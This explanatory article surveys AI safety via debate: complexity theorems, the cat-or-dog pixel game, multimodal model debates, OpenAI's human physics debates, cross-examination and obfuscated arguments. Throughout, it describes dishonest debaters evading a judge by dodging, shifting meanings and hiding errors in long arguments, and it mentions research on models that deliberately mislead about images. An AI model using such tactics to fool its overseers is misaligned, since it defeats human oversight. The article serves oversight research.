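In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge needs to read in such a debate. In their version, Alice writes out every step of her calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means, then checks its result against its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

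Working out the parity of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 steps if each step combines two bits, so the judge reads about 13 bits. No method could bring this below ten, because the answer depends on every bit. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the figure at around 20. The number of bits the judge reads rises slowly with the length of the calculation, to about 43 for a trillion steps. Like the 2018 theorem, these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

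They also depend on how the judge treats unchecked claims. By the end of the parity debate, the judge has seen only one of the 1,024 bits, which alone gives no information about whether the total is odd or even. A judge who believes only what they have checked still has a 50% chance of being right.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski raised this problem with the example of a debate over the sum of a long list of numbers, where the judge can add only two at a time. If the judge gives no credit for unchecked claims, a debater who splits the sum into halves gains nothing and gives the opponent more to attack. Paul Christiano replied that the judge should assume a debater could have defended any statement the opponent chose not to challenge. The judge then favors a debater who justifies an answer over one who only asserts it. Christiano acknowledged the assumption would not hold early in training,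 when debaters are still bad at spotting each other's errors.

Shah accepted that some questions do not split neatly into parts. On those, the judge would start and finish at 50%, which he considered acceptable because the debate had not misled anyone. He was also unconcerned by the judge who kept changing sides, since that happened only in an extremely unlikely world. Kovařík pointed out that a judge with mistaken expectations could also keep changing sides in an ordinary world.

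Kovařík agreed that his examples no longer work once debaters can challenge each other's claims. He had meant them as simple illustrations of more general problems, which he suspected would return in other forms. He suggested that for any judge and any set of rules, there is probably a limit to how much a debater can explain, and a true answer that needs more explanation will lose. It then matters whether a debater can show that a question is too hard to settle, without being able to use the same excuse for every question.

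"AI safety via debate" describes how debaters might test an admission of ignorance in a board game. Suppose the debate allows 100 moves, and Alice says the game is too long to decide in that many. The debaters then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Alice's admission was justified unless Bob wins within 100 moves. An equivalent test is harder to see for a question about, say, economic policy.

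### Cat or dog

The 2018 proposal also included a game that people could play in free conversation, and OpenAI's researchers built a website for it. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge sees only a blank background. The researchers recommended choosing at random which debater argues for the wrong animal.

The debaters can say whatever they like and draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees only the rectangles, on a blank background, until a debater reveals a pixel. Each debater can reveal one pixel over the whole game and, as in the MNIST game, neither can fake it.

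A single pixel shows very little of a picture, but a debater can also describe pixels without revealing them. Suppose Alice says that a whole patch of the picture is orange. If any pixel in that patch is another colour, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't challenge her claim, he is in effect admitting that it is true. Alice can therefore describe as much of the photograph as time allows, and any pixel she describes could be the one Bob checks.

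In the paper's example, the animal is a cat, Alice is honest, and Bob claims it is a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle around the spot and replies that grass would also show green at the rectangle's top or bottom. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything he has said. The argument narrows until the two disagree about a particular pixel, which Alice reveals.

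The researchers played the game informally. They reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew what they were doing, and that the honest debater usually won. They published no win rates and left formal experiments for later, so their report is encouraging but weak evidence.

A player who later wrote about several games also became more optimistic about debate. Lying was slow because the liar had to check whether each new statement, true or false, would cause trouble later, while the honest debater could just describe the picture. But the single pixel settled fewer disputes than the player had expected.

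Debating an image by drawing boxes and revealing a pixel worked best for the shape of the eyes. If one debater draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and the other draws a square one, they usually have to disagree about some pixel, and revealing it shows which shape is right. This fails when a cat's pupils are wide and round.

Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but a single pixel cannot show a whisker, because a whisker is a thin line. A pale pixel could be part of a whisker, but it could also be white fur or light reflecting off dark fur.

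Shades of grey caused a different problem. A liar can call a light grey pixel medium grey, and revealing the pixel proves little to a judge who has nothing to compare it with. The honest debater has then used up the only check and can't respond to a bigger lie. In one game, a debater revealed a dark grey pixel as part of the pupil. The opponent revealed the pixel next to it, which was almost black and really was part of the pupil. Both debaters had been truthful about the colours and disagreed only about what they meant.

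The player also worried that a liar might work from an altered copy of the photograph in which no pixel differed much from the original. Another participant answered that debaters could give exact colour values. An honest debater could then read out a long list of them, which would make honesty more likely to win even if it did not prove that the opponent was lying. The player replied that such a list would be of little use to a judge who was short of time or did not know how to interpret it.

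More serious difficulties arose when the debaters agreed on the facts. In one game, the player arguing honestly for a cat pointed out that it had a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs cannot have. This was strong evidence only for a judge who knew that fact about coats or trusted the player. A liar could have made up a similar rule about dogs, and no pixel in the photograph would have disproved it.

The players also tried an ambiguous drawing that one debater sincerely thought was a cat and the other a dog. They could agree about every pixel, and about features such as the pointed ears and large round pupils, and still disagree about the animal.

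Features such as ears, fur and noses each provide only some evidence, so the judge has to weigh them together. The player worried that a liar could make five separate arguments when the honest debater could disprove only one. OpenAI's "AI safety via debate" anticipated this kind of difficulty and suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. The paper warned that people often find arguments about probability hard to judge, and that this would need testing.

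### What the pixel game could not test

The central claim depends on how hard it is to keep a growing false story consistent. In the cat-or-dog game, Bob's blade of grass is part of such a story, and Alice tries to refute it with her reply about the thin rectangle. The MNIST game had neither kind of move. Its results show that real pixels chosen by two opponents tend to favour the true digit, but they are not evidence about whether a false story survives questioning.

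In a proper test of debate, the debaters must be able to make statements that can be false, that cover more than the judge can inspect, and that an opponent can challenge. Mathematical notation is enough to make such statements about parity and prime numbers. A game of Go can even serve as a debate without any statements, because a player who makes a move in effect claims to have the better position, and the rules determine who was right.

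Most questions that people want help with have no such rules and no agreed notation. Debaters need a shared language to say that a brown patch is a dog's ear, or that a traveller's passport will arrive too late.

In 2018, only people could argue at this level, so OpenAI's next experiments used human debaters. Ordinary language also gave dishonest debaters new ways to avoid being caught. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that dishonest debaters could often avoid giving a precise answer.

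### Pictures again, with language models

Language models that can interpret images can now debate pictures in words, without human debaters. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, had pairs of these models argue before a judge that could read text but not see the picture. The questions came from three existing tests covering perception, mathematics with diagrams, and college-level subjects.

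The researchers took four models of similar size, found questions on which two of them gave different answers, and had each of the two defend its own answer for two rounds. They did not tell any model to lie. The judge received the question, a description of the image from each debater, and the transcript of the debate. It could not see the image, so it had to rely on whether each debater's arguments made sense and matched that debater's own description.

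Adhikari and Lapata also ran a form of consultancy in which one model discussed its answer with the judge. In most debate experiments, the experimenters pick the consultant's answer at random, but this model argued for its own answer. The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions.

| Model | Its own answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
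| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The weaker models gained so much partly because the judge in a debate could choose a stronger opponent's answer. The results for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four, are a better guide to what debate added. After Qwen2.5-VL's debates, the judge's accuracy was 5.5 percentage points higher than the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL's own answers, but only 0.6 points higher than after consultancy.

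Debate had a clearer effect on how often models persuaded the judge of wrong answers. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right, whereas the models' win rates in debate roughly matched their accuracy.

The researchers then trained a weaker model, which had not taken part, on the reasoning in the judge's verdicts. Its average accuracy on tests left out of the training rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training it on verdicts from consultancy lowered its accuracy to 43.4%.

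These results are only indirect evidence for the central claim. The debaters defended answers they believed, so most of their false statements were probably mistakes, not lies. The judge was also larger than the debaters and trained to reason step by step, and its main disadvantage was that it could not see the picture. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledged that an eloquent model could still mislead such a judge by describing things that were not there.

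*Debate with Images*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies models that understand a picture correctly but deliberately give a misleading answer, by hiding an important detail, exaggerating what they can see or inventing something. The researchers built a collection of situations, called MM-DeceptionBench, to test for this behaviour.

In their version of debate, several AI agents take opposite sides on whether an answer is misleading, and each has to back up its claims by pointing to details in the picture. The researchers found that this helps expose misleading answers that a single AI judge may miss. Like the revealed pixel in the cat-or-dog game, the required evidence ties the debaters' claims to something in the picture. But these debates are used to check whether a system has misled someone, so they test debate as a way to audit models, not to train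 them to be honest.

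## Physics debates between people at OpenAI

In early 2019, no AI system could argue well enough in English for researchers to test debate with it. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that people take the debaters' place. A debate between two people, judged by a third, involves no machine learning, so researchers could study the human side of the proposal immediately and apply what they learned once language models could debate well enough.

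Irving and Askell thought the judge might be the weak point, because debate would amplify the judge's existing tendencies. Judges who give up a prejudice when someone points it out would become less biased, while those who like to hear it confirmed would reward the debaters for confirming it.

The researchers wanted experiments to show whether the winning strategy is honest, which is a harder question than whether honest people tend to win. Experts may have practice only at telling the truth about their subject, so an honest debater could win only because the opponent lies badly, a weakness that a trained AI system might not have.

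The judge also needs to be able to check some of what the debaters say. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge hasn't, the judge can't determine from their arguments whether it came up heads.

Irving and Askell described a few informal debates among OpenAI staff about theoretical computer science. In one of them, even the lay judge who was in the room throughout believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question but said so little that the honest debater never found out.

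A later debate, in which the judge could interrupt with questions, was about how fast a quantum computer can solve a standard logic problem. The dishonest debater claimed to know a fast method. The honest debater asked for an exact definition of one step, then argued that it broke the basic law of quantum physics that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. Everyone who judged the debate sided with the honest debater. Irving and Askell presented it as an illustration, not as data. Their main lesson from these debates was that the structure of a debate matters a great deal.

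### The questions and the target

*Writeup* describes a longer series of debates that Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

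It stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water, which is the amount of water it turns into, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.

The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, as many later experiments did, but preferred physics because the concepts themselves confuse people. A judge can know every relevant fact about the ice cube and still get the answer wrong. These debates therefore tested judges who had less skill than the debaters as well as less information, which is closer to the situation the 2018 proposal was written for.

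The team struggled to find good questions. For a puzzle about slinkies, videos showed what the spring did, but nobody on the team could explain why. Several other puzzles turned out to be ambiguous when the researchers tried to construct a dishonest argument and found a reasonable case for a different answer.

At first the researchers planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. The researchers would then compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with judges' accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation. That explanation might support the right or the wrong answer, much as in consultancy.

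The researchers gave up on this plan partly because the workers rushed. But debates still didn't work reliably with very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

The team wanted rules that gave honesty a clear and systematic advantage. A statistical comparison would have been of limited use at that point, because debate might have beaten a baseline by a few points while a clever liar still won often. So they chose a target that was harder to reach but quicker to check, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

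When a debate failed, they tried to identify the cause and write a rule to fix it. If a set of rules seemed to work, they planned to try to break it with harder questions and more devious liars.

### How liars escaped in free text

The case for debate depends on an honest debater being able to direct the judge's attention to the flaw in a false argument. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often prevent this by ignoring a question, pretending to misunderstand it or complaining that it was too vague to answer. The judge lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with, and both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

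In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater described ice whose density varied from place to place and asked, "Does the level still remain the same after melting, regardless of the variation?" The opponent dodged the question by replying, "What do you mean by the density varying?" and also asked a new question in the same reply. The honest debater now had two questions to respond to and still had no answer to the original one.

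Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by deciding how to approach the problem. They would break it down in a misleading way and then make a series of claims that were each true. If they did this persuasively, the honest debater spent the debate attacking their account and never got to present a better one.

A more careful judge would not solve this, for a reason Barnes gave the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2021. A layperson listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters know, but in a free-text debate the judge has no way to use that knowledge.

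The 2018 paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, did not hold reliably in these debates. Dishonest debaters often escaped refutation, even though their honest opponents understood the physics and the judges were capable and patient. Irving and his co-authors had said that whether the claim held would depend on the debaters, the subject and the judge. The physics debates suggested that, when people debate in ordinary language, it also depends heavily on the rules.

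### Rounds that narrow to one claim

The first repair was to replace free conversation with structured rounds, each about one disputed claim from the round before. By the end of 2019, a round worked like this:

1. Both debaters present an argument at the same time, made up of two to four short claims.
2. Each debater can object to the other's claims, or to the way they fit together.
3. Each debater accepts or contests the objections. An accepted objection becomes part of that debater's argument.
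4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no contested objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

A debater could no longer avoid an awkward point, because the debate could narrow to a single contested objection. The judge also had less to do, since they decided one narrow dispute instead of weighing two long arguments. They used the earlier rounds mainly as context.

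The second fix gave both debaters the same role. In an ordinary exchange, one side often makes a case while the other criticizes it, and whoever speaks first or last may have an advantage. Under the new rules, each debater made a case and criticized the other's, and neither saw the other's argument before writing their own, so the honest debater always had a chance to present the problem sensibly.

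The team still had to decide who would choose the next dispute. To make the test as hard as possible, they at first let the dishonest debater choose. *Debate update* (2020), a follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes a later version in which debaters gave up a small part of their score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points a few times to reach it, then earn them back by winning. A dishonest debater can steer the debate the same way, but if the opponent has made no mistake, they find nothing and lose the points. If choosing didn't lower their score, a dishonest debater could keep picking pointless questions and force a draw.

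Barnes and Christiano also had debaters argue over which of two answers to a question was better, because it isn't always clear whether a single statement is true. For example, "the king of France is bald" is hard to classify as true or false when France has no king. Each round also included the question of which answer the round's claims supported overall. This let the honest debater respond when every claim was true but the claims together were misleading.

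### Making a debater commit to a meaning

Structured rounds made another problem, ambiguity, worse. Each debater had only 250 characters for an argument, and each new round took a claim out of its context. Words that had seemed clear turned out to have several reasonable meanings, and the dishonest debater could switch between them.

One debate involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the side. Whether she is right depends on whether "the iceberg" includes the air.

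| What "the iceberg" means | "Its displacement increases" | "So water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | True | Doesn't follow |
| The ice and the trapped air | False | Would follow |

The argument as a whole fails under either meaning. But if Bob, the honest debater, objects that the displacement doesn't increase, Alice can say she meant the ice alone. If he objects that the water wouldn't spill over, she can say she meant the ice and the air. A judge who looks at only one of these disputes will find her answer reasonable.

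Bob could try to explain the trick, but this didn't work reliably within the character limit. The judge couldn't simply penalise vague wording either, because honest debaters also have to use it. The team expected the problem to get much worse with subjects harder than floating ice.

The third repair, cross-examination, lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made her statement. He asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument he will attack, so it can't pick the more convenient meaning.

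Either answer from the copy commits Alice to an argument with a visible flaw. If the copy says she meant the ice alone, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says she meant the ice and the air, he attacks the claim that the displacement increases.

Her other option is to answer unpredictably. But the rules let Bob put the question to about ten fresh copies and choose which answers to show the judge. If each copy picks one of the two meanings at random, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512. Otherwise Bob can show the judge two answers that contradict each other.

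A copy might also refuse to answer, or say that neither meaning is right. Bob can then rephrase the question, and if the copy still won't commit to an answer, he can quote its evasions to the judge. The team hoped this would be enough, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

Barnes told Filan that she had first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless, because nobody can prepare for every question an opponent might ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater that didn't know what had happened since.

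OpenAI's debaters were people, so the team couldn't save copies of them as a developer can with an AI model. The team's main substitute relied on good faith. If a debater gave an unexpected answer under cross-examination, both debaters went back to the original statement, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there.

Another idea was to give each debater a partner who waited outside the room. If Bob thought Alice had changed her meaning, her partner would read the debate only up to her original statement and answer the same question as Alice. Bob's partner would then read the whole debate and try to tell the two answers apart. Bob's team would win the debate if his partner guessed correctly. The researchers had not tested this when *Writeup* appeared, and a reader soon found a flaw. A random guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose should challenge, even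 if it doesn't suspect a change in meaning.

Shifting meanings are still a problem in debates between language models. The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each model to keep to one coherent line of reasoning throughout a debate, because the researchers were concerned that models trained to be truthful would otherwise use ambiguous wording to drift towards the same position.

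### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. According to the 2018 theorem, ideal debaters can lead a limited judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE. The theorem's method of halving a long calculation works only if Alice can tell the judge exactly what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, Alice can describe it only vaguely and can later change what her description means, as with the iceberg.

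With cross-examination, the limit rises to the class NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). It resembles NP, the class of problems where a judge can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", except that the evidence can be far too long for any judge to read. The length of the evidence may double with every item added to the question.

Suppose a short rule describes a map of a quadrillion countries, and Alice falsely claims that three colours are enough to colour it so that no two neighbours match. In an ordinary debate, Bob can ask her for the colour of one country and then of its neighbour, but she will name a different colour the second time. She can keep doing this without having a complete colouring in mind.

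Under cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about one country and another copy about its neighbour. Neither copy knows what he asked the other. If both use the same fixed colouring, at least two neighbouring countries must share a colour, because no correct colouring exists. Bob asks about that pair and shows the judge the two matching answers. If the copies make up colours as they go, he can ask several of them about the same country until two disagree. The judge only has to check two answers, although the full colouring has a quadrillion entries.

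The 2018 theorem left open whether debate helps the judge, because nobody has proved that PSPACE contains any problem that the judge couldn't solve alone in a reasonable time. Complexity theorists have proved that NEXP does contain such problems, so in theory debate with cross-examination is certain to let the judge solve some problems that the judge couldn't solve alone.

The result still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which of a quadrillion countries to ask about, and no real debater could search them all.

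Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the name "cross-examination" for their rule that the judge checks only one disputed step of a long calculation. They applied this rule to the judge's own work, with one debater writing out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict and the other disputing one of them. They proved that this method can settle any question an ordinary debate can settle efficiently, while the judge reads very little of the transcript.

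### Testing the new rules

The researchers changed the rules of the physics debates as they went, mostly tested them on each other and a few contractors, and sometimes had one person play both debaters, so the debates were not controlled trials. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing, and described it as "fiddling around". Neither of the project's two write-ups gives a success rate, so it is unclear how close the final rules came to the 90% target.

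A few debates in which a liar escapes are enough to show that a set of rules has a weakness. Experiments like these are less able to confirm that rules work, because someone better at deception might get around a rule even if the people who wrote it can't.

In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited volunteers who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest debater against trained honest debaters. By then the project was again using paid online judges, who had five minutes to judge the final round. According to Barnes and Christiano, judges qualified by answering five out of five critical reasoning questions correctly and getting at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but would still find the debate questions hard.

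Barnes thought the new rules had largely fixed the problems of ambiguity and of keeping the debate on the right point. If so, the central claim can hold in ordinary language, but only under much stricter rules than those in the 2018 paper, which described a free exchange of statements.

It was less clear that anyone could train AI systems under these rules. The judges were told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, but early in training both might be lying, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives neither a reason to lie less.

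Cross-examination might also make training unstable. A liar does best if its copies all give the same answer but its opponent, another copy of the same model, can't predict it. *Writeup* compares this to rock, paper, scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't secretly agree on it. Each team can follow any reasoning the other uses to coordinate. The researchers suspected that the game had no equilibrium, which would be a problem for both the equilibrium claim and the training claim.

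By the end of 2020, the debates had also shown that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with an error that neither side could find, and none of the new rules could fix this problem.

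## Flawed arguments that neither debater can locate

Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument that supports a false answer even though nearly every step is true. Both debaters know the answer is wrong, so they know the argument contains an error, but neither can find it.

The honest debater can answer an obfuscated argument only by saying that each step has a small chance of being false, so the judge has no specific step to check.

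### A number that is hard to factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Its makers published the number but not the primes, and nobody has published a practical way to find them.

Showing that such a number isn't prime is much easier. If p is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 (16,384) by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can run tests of this kind on a 617-digit number almost instantly.

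In Barnes and Christiano's example, two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048 has any smaller prime factors. The honest debater presents the result of a test, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but is assumed to have no way of telling which.

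In the example as stated, an honest debater who knows that the number is a product of two different primes can always name a false claim, because one factor is below the number's square root and the other is above it. The dishonest debater can prevent this by discussing only factors below the square root, since a number with no prime factor up to its square root must be prime. Exactly one of the two claims is then false, and the honest debater can't tell which.

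A debater who could always tell which half of the range contains the factor could factor RSA-2048 in about 1,024 steps, because there are about 2^1,024 numbers below its square root. A debater who has to guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the right half ten times in a row. The debate will therefore almost certainly end on a true statement, such as that some particular number doesn't divide RSA-2048, and the honest debater will lose.

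### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, saying that the proof behind the test contains an error that is hard to locate. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater defends and the other says is flawed somewhere. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

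Barnes and Christiano did not expect RSA-2048 itself to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge would then treat a failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, but not for the claim that the number has no factors.

The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. The team built obfuscated arguments about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and thought it could build them for every physics question it had studied. It saw no way to find the errors except by checking every claim.

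Honest arguments were also long. Two of them contained about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. At the points where those arguments ended, the debaters' probabilities were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

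They also described a way to hide an error. To defend a claim C, a debater picks a statement B that is about as likely to be true as false, then replaces C with two new claims. One of them is "B ⇒ C", which means "if B is true, then C is true". In logic, this is false only when B is true and C is false.

| | B ⇒ C | (B ⇒ C) ⇒ C |
|---|---|---|
| C is true | True | True |
| C is false, B is true | False | True |
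| C is false, B is false | True | False |

If C is false, exactly one of the new claims is false, and finding out which requires knowing whether B is true. The debater can then split both claims using new statements. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

The debater looks for a natural-sounding subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After repeating this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false assumptions that make the false answer easy to defend.

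One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this kind. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to explain. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, but be unable to justify this to a layperson.

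### What limited debaters can establish

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real debaters to have. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a debater could use its own concepts as shortcuts through an enormous argument, without reading it all.

They concluded that this hope was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a reasonable amount of computation, the judge can trust roughly the conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is an adviser with unlimited power, and he writes a single proof of reasonable length. Arthur checks it in a reasonable time and may toss coins to decide what to look at. A yes-or-no question is in MA if the following holds:

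- When the answer is yes, Merlin can write a proof that Arthur accepts with a probability above 2/3.
- When the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof with a probability below 1/3.

Arthur can repeat the check to make mistakes as rare as he likes. MA is therefore much like NP, except that the checker can use randomness.

Debate falls to about this level because the honest debater can be sure of finding an error only in an argument short enough to search completely. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that if arguments are that short, both debaters could write theirs out in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for mistakes, so there would be little need for a complicated debate.

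This limit matters in practice because people often know things they can't prove step by step. A physicist may be right to be 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line. A language model trained on vast amounts of text probably has much more knowledge of this kind.

Obfuscated arguments are a serious problem for the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar can easily produce such an argument and refuting it may take more computation than anyone has. They also undermine the short-debate claim, because following one line of argument can replace checking the whole tree only if somebody knows which line to follow.

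Barnes and Christiano thought debate could still work if an argument was small enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper from April 2025, still described avoiding the problem as an area of active research.

### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate for debaters with limited computing power, which they called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge:

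- The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.
- The judge must need far fewer human judgements than the full argument contains, and ideally a fixed number however long it is.

They met both requirements by having Alice write out her whole argument and the judge check only the step that Bob disputes. Their main theorem covers any calculation whose steps a person could check. For a calculation with T steps, each debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The result still holds if Alice must first find a solution and then write out an argument that it is correct.

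An obfuscated argument fails under this rule because Bob can read every step. The theorem assumes he can predict how a person would judge each step, so he finds the error by checking them one by one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allowed for human judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She estimates that 75% of people would call the study clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

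This version works only if small errors in predicting people's judgements can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. A number K measures how far they can add up, and the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K². The published constants are too large for practical use, since even with K equal to 1, the judge would need about 20 million answers on the disputed step. The theorem concerns how the required work grows with the length of the argument. A practical version would have to accept less certainty.

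Alice's argument must also be short enough to write out in full. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. If Alice wrote only her own 1,000 steps and then expanded the one that Bob disputed, she would write 2,000.

But Bob would then have to choose a step before seeing its explanation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up, explains that Alice could recreate the obfuscated argument by filling her list with claims that neither of them can assess, such as "there is no prime factor in this range".

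The follow-up explored a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer such questions. He multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy says a range contains no factor when Bob knows it does, Alice fails the test. This works only if Bob can make up problems that look just like Alice's and whose answers he knows. He can do that with multiplication, but for some puzzles, producing even one solved example is as hard as solving a puzzle from scratch. The follow-up left open which questions would allow such a test.

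### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to debates that explore only part of an argument but stopped requiring Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

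Before the first round, Alice answers a yes-or-no question and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
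4. A trusted random process picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. If the current claim would be true in that case, the result is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
5. Alice's reward depends on how far this result is from Bob's earlier probability. She gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one, while Bob gets the opposite.
6. Alice picks the subclaim for the next round.

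In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob lies early and is caught later, he loses more than he gained.

Suppose Alice falsely says that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob is sure that one range does but doesn't know which, so he gives each a 10% chance of containing it. These chances are consistent with his earlier estimate that the number is not prime, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two.

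She then picks a range and says that Bob's 10% is too high. If she doesn't know where the factor is, she has a 90% chance of being right and gaining 0.1, the amount Bob was off by, and a 10% chance of being wrong and losing 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. To gain on average, she would have to know something about where the factor is that Bob doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that gives her almost no reward for wrong answers, on average, and takes only moderately more computation than hers. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth.

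Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the right answers. The theorem therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training will produce one. The bound on Bob's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, and with ten subclaims it includes a factor of about a billion.

### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob can use the same tactic dishonestly. Suppose Alice gives a correct proof in ten steps, and Bob says that exactly one step is wrong, with a 10% chance for each. If he were right, the proof would fail, so his ten slightly false estimates together support his completely false claim that the conclusion is wrong. But Alice can show only that he was off by ten percentage points on one step.

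The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the main claim. If Bob's probability for every subclaim is off by at most ε, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion must be at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

A claim about the majority of a large body of evidence can be stable. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. These studies lose their majority only if a quarter of them, or 50, are wrong. To reject the claim outright, Bob must give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, an error big enough for Alice to exploit. This argument has a ρ of 4.

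A proof is unstable when every step is essential. With ten steps, Bob needs only 10% doubt about each, so ρ is 10. With 100 steps, he needs only 1%, so ρ is 100.

Instability increases the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal. That number grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With ten rounds, it is about a million if ρ is 4 and ten billion if ρ is 10. For an argument with ten subclaims at each level, ten billion is no fewer than ordinary debate would need if Bob picked subclaims at random.

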